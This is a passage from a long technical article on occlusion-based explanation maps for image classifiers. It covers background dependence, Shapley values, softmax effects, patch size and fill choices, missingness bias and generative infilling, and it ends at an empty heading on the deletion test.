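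This 13.3% isn't directly comparable with AlexNet's 3.83%, so the difference doesn't show that networks have become more dependent on backgrounds. Instead of painting the objects black, Bersch and colleagues used a program that fills the gap with plausible scenery, which makes the images look much more normal. Xiao's group avoided such programs because they can reveal the correct label, for instance by filling a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues inspected every background and discarded the bad ones, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

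They then made 953,862 composites to test whether a less fitting background does more harm. They measured how well an object fits using the weights in a classifier's last layer, where each class has its own list of numbers. Two classes are close if their lists point in similar directions. After averaging these distances over ten networks, they ranked all the objects for each background by their distance from the background's original object.

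All 35 networks were less accurate on the most distant objects than on the closest, by 9 to 19 points. The average decline was 14.5 points, and 9.9 after adjusting for the objects' size and position and for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others. Adding measurements of the contrast at the cut-out edges barely changed the trend. This is the best answer so far to the objection that such experiments measure only the effects of bad cutting and pasting.

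This pattern doesn't hold for every background. For 76 of the 260, accuracy tended to rise with distance, more often in scenes that people had built or lived in. The pattern also depends on how distance is measured. When distances were based on the meanings of the class names, accuracy first fell and then rose. So "distant" here refers to how image classifiers arrange their classes, which may not match what a person would find out of place.

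The composites also show that finding an object isn't enough to classify it correctly. Bersch and colleagues worked out which class each image patch supported most strongly in a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. In some of its errors, many patches supported the correct class but the final prediction was wrong. A rule that sometimes switched the prediction to the network's second choice, based partly on how tightly the patches supporting that class clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct predictions wrong. They tuned the rule on the same images, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Still, the result suggests that the network had information about the object and its position that didn't reach the output, and an occlusion map of the class probability could easily miss this information.

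How much the background affects CLIP's accuracy depends a lot on how one measures it. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. It barely changed for a few classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

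They then used a kind of occlusion to study CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They grouped similar patches of an image, blocked CLIP from using one group at a time, and measured how much the match with the predicted class weakened. This hides part of the image without adding a grey square. The wrong answer rested mainly on the background in only 9.1% of the errors, while 46.6% came from confusing similar things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a kind of gibbon).

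Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove reliance on the background. Their example is CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set that is supposed to have unusual backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors that came from the background was almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Differences in pose, size and viewpoint may explain much of the rest.

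Their count could also be too low. Suppose CLIP recognizes a chimpanzee in a forest but labels it a siamang in a kitchen. The evidence for "siamang" is on the animal, so this would count as an error about the object, even though CLIP was right when the forest was there. The 9.1% measures how often the background suggests a wrong answer. The edited images are better suited to measuring how often it helps CLIP reach a right one.

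Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, may have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether they rely on associations that usually hold but sometimes fail. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that they may rely on the background even when the object is absent or hard to see. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 networks, none of this type, so their figures may not apply to these models.

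Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that the image-processing parts of CLIP and the newer, related SigLIP 2 are still vulnerable to links between objects and backgrounds. They reduced the problem by using synthetic images to separate the two in the models' internal representations. They tested this method on Waterbirds, a set of composite images that show land birds and water birds against land or water. In the hardest version, every water bird in the training data is on water and every land bird is on land. The method was still right more than 90% of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

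## What the drop from hiding one patch measures, mathematically

The drop from hiding one patch depends on how the network combines that patch with the others, so an occlusion map can miss a background that the output depends on.

Let f be the output of interest, x the photograph and p the patch. The occlusion score of the patch is

R(p) = f(x) − f(x with p replaced by the fill)

This is the drop from the 2013 test, except that f can be any output, such as the raw score S(c) instead of the probability. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 explanation methods into one framework with three choices: how to remove part of the input, which output to record, and how to summarize the results. Occlusion replaces the removed part with a fixed value, records the prediction, and removes one part at a time. The fill can affect the result, but in the invented examples below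 it removes the patch's evidence and adds none.

### The link to the gradient

The linear approximation behind gradient maps also gives an estimate of the occlusion score:

R(p) ≈ Σ (x(u) − g(u)) · ∂f/∂x(u), with the sum running over all pixel values u in the patch.

Here g(u) is the fill, and the derivative is taken at the original photograph. When the fill is zero, each term is the pixel value times its derivative. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero.

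If f is linear, the formula is exact, but an occlusion map can still differ from a gradient map because the gradient map leaves out the factor (x(u) − g(u)), the size of the change. Covering a grey pixel with the same grey doesn't change the output, however large the derivative is. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor who puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. Her capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The second looks more important by its derivative, which is 10 rather than 1.05. But her final capital would be $105,000 lower without the first investment and only $10,000 lower without the second.

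Ancona and colleagues make the first-order formula exact for nonlinear functions, one input at a time, by replacing the derivative at x with its average as the input changes from the fill value to its value in x. This also works for a patch if all its pixels change together. The first-order formula is therefore wrong whenever the derivative at x is far from this average.

When a function saturates, or levels off, its derivative may not show how much removing an input would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, but removing the input would lower the output by 1.

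The softmax saturates too. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives the derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own pre-softmax score as P(c) · (1 − P(c)). Suppose a network with two classes gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, and covering the dog lowers only that class's score, by 5. The derivative is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the first-order estimate of the drop in probability is 0.05. The actual drop is 0.59, from 0.99 to 0.40. The estimate is worst for predictions like this one, where the probability is close to 1.

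### Two identical dogs

Suppose a photograph shows two identical dogs, and the score for "dog" is max(a, b), where a and b are the evidence from each dog and equal 1 when it is visible. Hiding the first dog leaves max(0, 1) = 1, so its occlusion score is 0, and the same is true of the second. The occlusion map is therefore blank, even though the score depends entirely on the dogs and falls to 0 when both are hidden. Bazzani's group encountered nearly this situation with an image of two golden retrievers.

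A gradient map doesn't help here. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, whose output stays the same if either one alone is set to 0. The derivatives with respect to both inputs are also zero, because the network has saturated.

The opposite error occurs when the network needs both parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function f = x₁ · x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input's occlusion score is 1. The scores add up to 2, although the original output was only 1. Tanaka's pear cell, which needed both the head and the body, behaved this way.

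### Strong evidence in one place, weak evidence in many

Suppose one patch contains the object and contributes 0.5 of the output, while 50 background patches contribute 0.01 each, for another 0.5. The occlusion score is 0.5 for the object and 0.01 for each background patch. On the map, the object looks 50 times as important as any background patch, but the background as a whole contributes just as much as the object.

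Every score on this map is correct, but it is a mistake to compare the object with one background patch at a time. Adding up the scores over the whole background would give the other 0.5, but only because the contributions in this example are independent. If the background provided its 0.5 whenever at least ten of its patches were visible, each background patch would score zero, and so would their sum.

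This example doesn't quite fit the Pomeranian result, because hiding the object here leaves an output of 0.5, whereas covering the dog's face left a probability of about 0.1. If the evidence were additive, everything outside the square could have contributed only about 0.1 on balance. But the output may depend on the face and the background together. Suppose it is 0.9 times the visible share of the background, and zero when the face is covered. Covering one of 50 background patches then lowers the output by only 0.018, while covering all of them lowers it by 0.9. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the whole background at once.

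Ancona and colleagues found a case of spread-out evidence in a convnet that classifies handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, one gradient-based method gave high importance to the empty space in the middle, but hiding one pixel at a time did not. They then removed pixels in the order of importance given by each map. The occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the gradient-based order had the larger effect. Apparently the pixels in the middle had little effect individually but a large effect when many were removed together.

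They also removed random sets of pixels and compared the change in output with the sum of those pixels' individual occlusion scores. The correlation weakened as the sets grew. They proved that none of the five methods they compared can give the right total for sets of every size unless the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel cannot describe all the ways pixels jointly affect the output.

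### Competition between classes

Even a clear drop in a class's probability can be ambiguous, since it may come from a rival's higher score. With two classes whose scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of

e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 2 and 1, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.73 for the first class. If hiding a patch raises the second score to 2, that probability falls to 0.50. The occlusion score is the drop of 0.23, although the network's evidence for the first class is unchanged. The drop would be the same if the first score had fallen to 1 instead, so the occlusion map shows the same value in both cases.

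*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) compares maps of a class's raw score with maps of its probability. For similar classes, such as dog breeds, the raw-score maps look much alike, while the probability maps differ. In an elephant photograph, the probability maps showed that the network used the ears to distinguish between three types of elephant. So the raw score is better for finding evidence for a class, and the probability is better for finding what separates it from competing classes.

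In the Pomeranian photograph, the rival was "tennis ball". The softmax formula can be rearranged to give

ln [P(c) / (1 − P(c))] = S(c) − ln Σ exp S(k), with the sum running over all classes k other than c.

When the probability of "Pomeranian" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its log-odds fall from 2.2 to −2.2. The score for "Pomeranian" has therefore dropped by 4.4 relative to the combined score of the other classes. The "Pomeranian" score may have fallen by 4.4, the combined score may have risen by 4.4, or both may have changed.

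The "tennis ball" label doesn't show whether covering the dog's face changed the ball's own score, because the ball was visible from the start. Suppose the scores were 5 for "Pomeranian" and 2 for "tennis ball". If covering the face lowers the "Pomeranian" score to 1, the label becomes "tennis ball" even though the ball's score is still 2. But the ball's score could also have risen, if the network had learned to lower it when a dog's face is present. Maps of the two raw scores would have distinguished these cases, but Zeiler and Fergus published only the probability and the label. In both cases the output depends on the region containing the face, so their main conclusion about this photograph still holds.

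Raw scores have a different weakness, which is that they can change when the probabilities don't. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) uses them to define the occlusion score, but Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same number to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If hiding some sky lowers all 1,000 scores by 3, the raw-score map for "Pomeranian" shows a drop of 3 there, although the classification is the same. Two networks can also give identical probabilities and have very different raw-score gradients, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't determine any amount added equally to all the scores.

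The difference between two raw scores, such as S("Pomeranian") − S("tennis ball"), avoids this problem because the shared part cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, its map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target's raw-score map and each rival's. The paper describes the choice between scores and probabilities as still debated.

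### One term of a Shapley value

The map of the two dogs is blank because the experimenter hides each dog only while the other is visible. She could also hide one dog and then measure the effect of hiding the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, averages the effect of hiding a patch over every order in which the patches could be hidden.

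Divide the photograph into d patches and let v(T) be the output when only the patches in the set T are visible. The Shapley value of patch p is

φ(p) = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(T ∪ {p}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over all sets T of other patches, and |T| is the number of patches in T. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of p, the amount by which the output rises when p joins the patches in T. The first bracket is a weight. If someone uncovers the patches one by one in random order, it is the probability that exactly those in T come before p.

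The occlusion score is the marginal contribution of p when T contains all the other patches. It is therefore one term of the sum, with a weight of 1/d, or about 2% of the total weight when there are 49 patches. Covert and colleagues describe occlusion as an average that puts all its weight on this term. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the Shapley value as an occlusion analysis with a much broader set of patterns.

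The experimenter can uncover the two dogs in two orders. In each, the first dog raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each dog contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the whole photograph and the output with everything hidden, but occlusion scores do not always do so.

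But the average also discards information. The table compares three ways of combining the evidence from two dogs.

| Output | Occlusion score of each dog | Drop from hiding both | Shapley value of each dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b): either dog is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a + b) / 2: each adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(a, b): both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, but the occlusion scores differ from row to row. Hiding each object and then both reveals more about how a network uses them than the Shapley average does. Using Shapley values also doesn't change the result in the example with 50 background patches. The amount each patch adds there doesn't depend on which others are visible, so the object still gets 0.5 and each background patch 0.01.

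Sarpong and Commey call occlusion a "single-coalition Shapley estimate" and say it is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. The two dogs are a counterexample. If separate coin tosses decide whether each dog appears in a photograph, the dogs are independent, but in a photograph that shows both, each still has an occlusion score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5. The two methods agree if the features' contributions are additive, which depends on the network as well as on how often features appear together.

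The average also takes far more computation than occlusion. With 49 patches that don't overlap, occlusion takes 50 runs of the network. An exact Shapley value takes 2⁴⁹ runs, or about 563 trillion, which would last almost 18 years at a million runs per second. Researchers therefore estimate it from a random sample of orders. A thousand orders would take about 48,000 runs, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Most of these runs also use images with many hidden patches, which look even less like photographs than an image with one grey square.

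### In what sense the score is causal

An occlusion score is the result of an experiment in which only the patch changes. Covert and colleagues connect this to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect. The score is therefore a causal effect, but *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) warns that such results apply to "the exact subset and modification" tested, so they don't automatically carry over to another patch or fill.

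A score of zero shows only that the patch wasn't a but-for cause, one without which the result would have been different. The patch may still have played a causal role. If an image contains two dogs and either is enough to produce the label "dog", then neither is a but-for cause of the label, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused it. Philosophers call this problem over-determination. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) explains that a broader notion, actual causality, was designed to handle it.

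*Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) applies this notion to classifiers. A pixel is a cause of the label if, once some set of other pixels is hidden, hiding that pixel too would change the label. If the smallest such set has k pixels, the pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If we treat each dog as one pixel, the label depends on the first dog once the second is hidden, so k is 1 and each dog has responsibility 1/2. If any one of 50 patches of lawn were enough for the label, each would have responsibility 1/50.

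Researchers also disagree about what removing a patch should mean. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the output over everything the hidden region might contain, given what is still visible. If a dog's body is visible, the region above its shoulders almost certainly contains a dog's head, so the average probability of "dog" would hardly fall. A grey square is a forced replacement, which tests what the network does when the head isn't there. Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers object that averages of this kind confuse association with causation, while others object that forced replacements test the model on inputs that never occur. Forced replacement seems better for testing whether a network uses the object or its surroundings, because the average mostly puts another dog's head where the first one was.

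Neither version predicts the output for a real photograph of the same place without the dog. That photograph would show grass where the dog had been, probably with no lead, shadow or ball, and it might be framed differently. A grey square over the dog leaves the lead, shadow, ball and framing unchanged. The network might still output "Pomeranian" because of the ball and the lead, or it might output a label that never appeared on the label map, and the only way to find out is to run it on photographs without dogs.

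## How the size, colour and content of the patch change the result

In the invented examples, we assumed that covering a patch only removes evidence. Real occluders also add some, and how much depends on their size, shape and fill. Zeiler and Fergus used only grey squares, so we need experiments with other patches to judge how far their conclusions hold.

### Size

*Grad-CAM* compares occlusion maps of one photograph for the class "tiger cat", made with square masks 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. It recommends 35 pixels, chosen by eye, as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

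On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 10-pixel square covers 0.2% of the area, a 35-pixel square 2.4% and a 90-pixel square 16%. A small square may hide too little to affect the output, for example when it covers only one of a dog's eyes. A large square has a clearer effect but blurs the map. A square k pixels wide overlaps a feature 20 pixels wide at 20 + k − 1 positions along a row. If the network depends on that feature, the dip on the map can therefore be 54 pixels wide for the 35-pixel square and 109 for the 90-pixel square.

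*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* settles on 10 pixels instead, using a different fill and averaging over overlapping windows. The researchers were surprised that changing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the resulting maps were hard to interpret. They also note that the maps for large windows are not just averages of the maps for small ones, which is what we'd expect if pixels affect the output jointly, as with the two dogs.

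Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much patch size changes the map. Using the same network, they made maps of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with grey squares 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide, and compared all ten pairs of maps for each photograph. The maps differed by all three similarity measures.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels on a network that marks flooded areas in radar images 512 pixels wide. Smaller patches had smaller effects on the output. A drop of 0.2 therefore means little unless the experimenter also gives the patch size. Dividing by the patch's area doesn't make the drops comparable, because the effects of separate pixels don't simply add up. A large patch over a narrow river also covered the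 land on both sides, so its single score did not show whether the river or the land had affected the output.

### Shape and silhouettes

A grey patch that follows the exact outline of a bird still shows that something bird-shaped was there, which is why Bazzani's group hid boxes instead of exact segments.

Agarwal and Nguyen's results give a rough idea of how much such outlines help. They used a segmentation program to find the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced exactly that region in four ways, and ran Inception-v3 on the altered images.

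| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| A blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Scenery from a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A grey patch leaves the object's outline visible, while generated scenery mostly hides it, so the outline may account for some of the 4.4-point difference in accuracy between them. Noise also leaves the outline visible but gave the lowest accuracy of all, probably because it disrupts the network's use of the rest of the photograph. Grey may do the same to a lesser degree, which would hide part of the outline's contribution. So the fill with the lowest accuracy isn't necessarily the one that removes the object most cleanly.

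A box hides the object's outline but also some of the surroundings, and its proportions can still hint at the object. Schlegel and Hänsch found that patches following the natural boundaries in an image gave more readable maps than squares did, because each patch contained mostly one kind of surface. But those patches are also the most likely to leave a silhouette. To test whether a network relies on the object or its context, it makes sense to try both a patch that follows the object's outline and a box. If the output falls much more with the box, the cause could be the lost silhouette or the lost surroundings. Covering a similar area of background alone can help tell which.

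### Why a grey square is an unusual input

Grey is a popular fill because most image classifiers turn a grey square into a block of zeros. Before the first layer, they subtract the average colour of the training photographs, which is a mid-grey. Bazzani and colleagues describe this as also switching off the corresponding units in the convolutional layers.

A grey square, which reaches the network as zeros, only approximately removes the part of the photograph it covers. A filter entirely inside the square multiplies its weights by zeros, but many networks then add a constant, so the output needn't be zero. At the border, the filter covers both zeros and photograph, and it may respond as it would to any sharp edge. Few training photographs contain a flat grey square, so training doesn't teach the network to ignore one. As *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation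 in Deep Feature Space* points out, it's then unclear whether a drop in the network's score comes from the hidden region or from the strangeness of the image.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions had little to do with its original ones. When half the patches were black, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

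In another experiment, the least important patches were blacked out first, and the predictions changed quickly. If the black patches had only removed information, the predictions should have stayed the same for a while.

Jain and colleagues tested how fill colour affects LIME, a method that covers many random sets of image segments and fits a weighted sum to the outputs to estimate each segment's effect. They made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight colours. The maps agreed on the most important regions hardly more often than random maps would. Agarwal and Nguyen had found a related problem. The most probable class for about 20.5% of LIME's greyed images was jigsaw puzzle, maze or a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood.

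These results cast more doubt on LIME than on the 2013 test, because LIME hides many regions at once. A single 35-pixel square covers 2.4% of a photograph and doesn't form a crossword-like pattern. But one square that covered about 10% of a photograph still led a network to classify a French horn as a "notebook".

### Leaving patches out

A convnet slides its filters over a complete grid, so every position needs some value. A vision transformer instead takes a list of patches, each with a record of its position, and the experimenter can leave some out. Jain and colleagues call this dropping tokens. When they did it with a small vision transformer, its predictions stayed spread over the classes and usually didn't change, even with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

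However, their main comparison changes both the network's design and the way patches are removed. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) used black patches on a vision transformer trained to detect brain tumours. Its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. So using a transformer isn't enough to avoid the bias if the patches are still black.

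Retraining also helps. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions became much more stable under occlusion. But as with Hide-and-Seek, this produces a different network, so its occlusion maps don't show what the original one relied on.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its outputs. They take the list z of class scores for a masked image and compute

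R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a grid of weights and b a list of constants. They choose both so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the unmasked one as often as possible. On the brain scans, this reduced the bias and improved the maps from LIME. The method needs only the network's scores. With 1,000 classes, though, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler version with one weight per class when there isn't enough data to fit them all.

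Using this correction to test whether a network depends on an object is risky. Some of the masks used for fitting will have hidden the tumour, and the fitting still favours restoring the answer "tumour". The correction uses only the scores, so it can't adjust for which region is missing, but it could still shrink a real drop in the score.

### Averaging over plausible content

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* replaces the grey square with many samples of what might have been there. This builds on Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's idea of averaging over the values of a feature. The researchers tried two sources of samples. The simpler one is to paste in the same region of other photographs. The other takes the surroundings into account, and works as follows:

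1. Place a window of 10 by 10 pixels on the photograph, inside a larger patch of 14 by 14.
2. Draw new content for the window from a normal distribution fitted to image patches, given the pixels in the border between the two.
3. Run the network on the altered photograph, and repeat for ten draws.
4. Average the ten probabilities to get P̄(c), and compute the weight of evidence, W = log₂[P(c) / (1 − P(c))] − log₂[P̄(c) / (1 − P̄(c))].
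5. Move the window by one pixel and start again. Each pixel's final value is its average over all the windows that contained it.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to an average of 0.5, W is log₂ 9 − log₂ 1, or about 3.2. A negative value means the original content lowered the probability of the class.

The maps that used the surroundings were more concentrated on the object. When the patch was filled with content from other photographs, parts of a saxophone picture that were easy to predict from their neighbours also seemed important. The researchers judged this by eye on a small set of images, which is weaker evidence than a score over a dataset.

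The method is slow. A 224 by 224 photograph has 46,225 window positions, and at ten runs per position the network has to run 462,250 times. On a graphics card, one map took about 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, a deeper convnet from 2014.

Filling the patch with content predicted from the surrounding pixels changes what the map measures. To score highly, a region must affect the output and be hard to predict from the pixels around it. A piece of clear sky will mostly be replaced by more sky, so uniform backgrounds tend to score lower, though they don't disappear from the map entirely. In a photograph of a balloon, the sky still appeared to affect AlexNet's output, and more strongly than it affected the output of the other two networks.

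### Filling with a generative model

Agarwal and Nguyen compared a grey patch with one filled by DeepFill, a generative model that fills a hole in a photograph with content that fits the rest. The grey patch was 29 by 29 pixels and moved three pixels at a time, giving 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions. DeepFill generated new content for the patch at each position, and everything else stayed the same. They tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on scenes, using 2,000 correctly classified photographs for each.

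Results for the two fills, from Agarwal and Nguyen (lower is better throughout):

| Measure | Grey patch | Generated patch | Simple control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box error, ImageNet | 41.9% | 38.95% | 39.7% (whole photograph as the box) |
| Deletion score, ImageNet | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.208 (random map) |
| Deletion score, scenes | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.215 (random map) |

The deletion score is the average class probability as a program removes pixels in the map's order of importance, so lower is better. Maps made with the generated patch scored better every time. On the scene photographs, the map made with the grey patch scored worse than a random map, even though the deletion test turns pixels grey, which if anything should have favoured it. When the maps were used to draw boxes around objects, the generated patch only improved the method from slightly worse than boxing the whole photograph to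 slightly better.

In a test that bears directly on the 2013 maps, Agarwal and Nguyen placed a 53-pixel patch entirely outside the object's bounding box in 1,000 photographs. The probability of the class changed by 0.09 on average with a grey patch and by 0.04 with one generated by DeepFill. Some of the 0.05 difference may come from the network's use of the background rather than from a side effect of the grey. If the network used the grass around a dog, DeepFill would restore that evidence by painting more grass.

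Grey patches can be misleading about how much a network relies on context. In one example, a ResNet-50 gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, while greying out much of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. From these two results alone, a reader would conclude that the network relied mainly on the background. The drop was smaller when DeepFill filled in the same background region.

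The main objection to generative fills is that the generator may redraw the hidden part of the object. When the patch covers part of a freight car, DeepFill completes the car. The predicted probability of "freight car" then hardly falls, even if the classifier depends on that part, and a better generator would make this problem worse. Generative fills are therefore better suited to removing a whole object than to finding out which of its parts matter.

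Filling in the background instead of the object also goes wrong. Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird in 50 photographs and used DeepFill to generate the background, but the scenery it produced contained feathers and beaks. Using such images to test whether the network needs the background would add evidence for the bird.

What a generator puts in the patch also depends on the images it was trained on. A model trained on ordinary photographs will tend to replace a boat with water, so a classifier that recognizes boats by their water could still answer "boat". This fairly tests whether the classifier needs the boat, but not what it would do on dry land. Sridhar and colleagues likewise warn that realistic fills can introduce their own artefacts.

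### Comparing many settings at once

Most papers that introduce a new occlusion method change several settings at once, so it is hard to tell which one improved the maps. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested over 300 combinations of settings on three convnets and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. To score a map, they greyed out the photograph in steps, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important. The score is the difference in average class probability between the two runs, so higher is better.

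The biggest differences came from how many regions they hid at a time and how many images they used:

| Regions hidden in each image | Images per map | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One | at most 50 | 13.3 |
| All but one | at most 50 | 14.9 |
| Random sets | 400 | 22.3 to 24.1 |
| Random sets | 4,000 or 8,000 | 24.0 to 25.8 |

The 2013 test belongs in the first row because it hides one region at a time. Its low score is consistent with the mathematics, since this method can't reveal evidence that several regions share.

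Segments that followed the image's boundaries scored about 1 to 3 points higher than a grid of squares for the four formulas that Pihlgren and Främling tested with every way of choosing regions. For a given kind of region, these formulas differed by at most 1.4 points on average, except with random sets of only 50 images, where two formulas scored 16.0 and the two that fit a weighted sum scored 6.8. The weighted-sum formulas have to estimate about 50 numbers from 50 images, which is probably too few.

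To test the "smoothing" in its title, the study compared giving every pixel in a region the same score with letting the score fade towards the region's edge. For the same four formulas, fading added between 0.5 and 2.1 points, about as much as switching from one formula to another. All the patches had soft edges and were always filled with the same average colour, so the study doesn't show whether soft edges reduce a patch's side effects or which fill is best.

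Schlegel and Hänsch compared fills on their radar images, replacing patches with the lowest value in the image, the average value of the background, a random shade typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, or the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. Water is dark in radar images, so covering land with the lowest value makes it look like water. The resulting maps showed land as more important than water almost everywhere.

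In some cases, changing the fill reversed the conclusion. For one group of images with wide rivers, filling the patch with the background average made the water count as evidence for the network's flood map and the land as evidence against it. Shuffling the patch's pixels gave the opposite result for the same images and network. Shuffling keeps the brightness of a patch but destroys its arrangement, so the two fills remove different things, and each sensitivity map may correctly show the effect of what its fill removed.

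Finding a neutral fill is especially hard for radar images. The network has only two classes, so almost any fill looks like one or the other, and the network classified even random noise as water. A grey square in a photograph could resemble any of 1,000 classes, but usually resembles none of them strongly. A complete reversal is therefore less likely for photographs, but the radar images show that whether a fill is neutral depends on what the network has learned to associate with it.

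### What survives a change of patch

There is good evidence that the network's output depends on the object's region. Each of four ways of replacing the birds cut accuracy from 92.3% to 26.4% or less. Side effects of the grey fill can't explain the drop, because generated scenery lowered accuracy more than grey did. The birds' silhouettes can't explain it either, because they help the network keep the right answer.

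The Pomeranian result also looks reliable. The probability for that class fell by about 0.8, roughly nine times the average change that Agarwal and Nguyen measured for a grey patch outside the object. The Afghan hound result is less certain, because the probability fell by only about 0.2. Both comparisons are rough, since the networks differ and nobody outside the original project knows the size of the square used in 2013.

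The tests on hidden features also have support. Zhou's group used small patches of random content instead of grey squares and also found that a layer-5 feature depends mostly on a limited region. The part-consistency test is more doubtful. A grey square over the left eye adds the same four edges in roughly the same place in every dog photograph, which could make the features change in similar ways whatever the square covers.

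The finer details of an occlusion map are much less reliable. The width of the important region depends on the width of the patch. Small drops in the class score over the background may come from the patch's grey colour, and an odd entry on the label map, such as "ice lolly", may be partly a response to the patch itself.

Someone repeating the experiment should therefore use several patch sizes and at least two fills with different weaknesses, such as grey and a patch from another photograph. Each map should be reported with the patch's size, shape, fill and step, and with the average drop when the same patch lies outside the object. Experimenters should also record the most probable class at each position, since repeated predictions of "crossword" and "maze" are a sign that the network is responding to the patches. For random or generated fills, they should report the variation between draws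 and include some of the filled images, so that readers can check whether the generator has redrawn the dog. Schlegel and Hänsch add that experimenters should justify these choices for the images they are studying, because a fill that works for photographs may resemble water to a network trained on radar images.

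## Occlusion as a check on gradient and deconvnet heatmaps

Despite the side effects of the patch, hiding a region and running the network again is still the most direct way to test a heatmap made by another method. Gradient maps, deconvnet projections and layer-wise relevance propagation all send a signal backward through the network. Each uses its own rule for passing the signal through a layer, and a poor rule can still produce a convincing picture. Occlusion uses only forward passes, so it doesn't depend on those rules. Zeiler and Fergus used it as a check in 2013, when they hid the region shown in a deconvnet projection to see whether the feature's activity fell.

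*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, which combines the blocking rules of the gradient and the deconvnet, share the gradient's problem with saturation. Ancona and colleagues add that the values on a backward-pass map are hard to relate to an actual change in the output, while those on an occlusion map can be related to one.

Occlusion is only a partly independent check, though, because it uses the same network, which may behave erratically on altered images, and the result depends on what fills the hidden region. When a heatmap and an occlusion test disagree, the disagreement therefore doesn't show which is wrong. For example, if an image contains two identical dogs, a heatmap that correctly highlights both will seem wrong when the experimenter hides only one, because the network can still detect the other.

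### The deletion test

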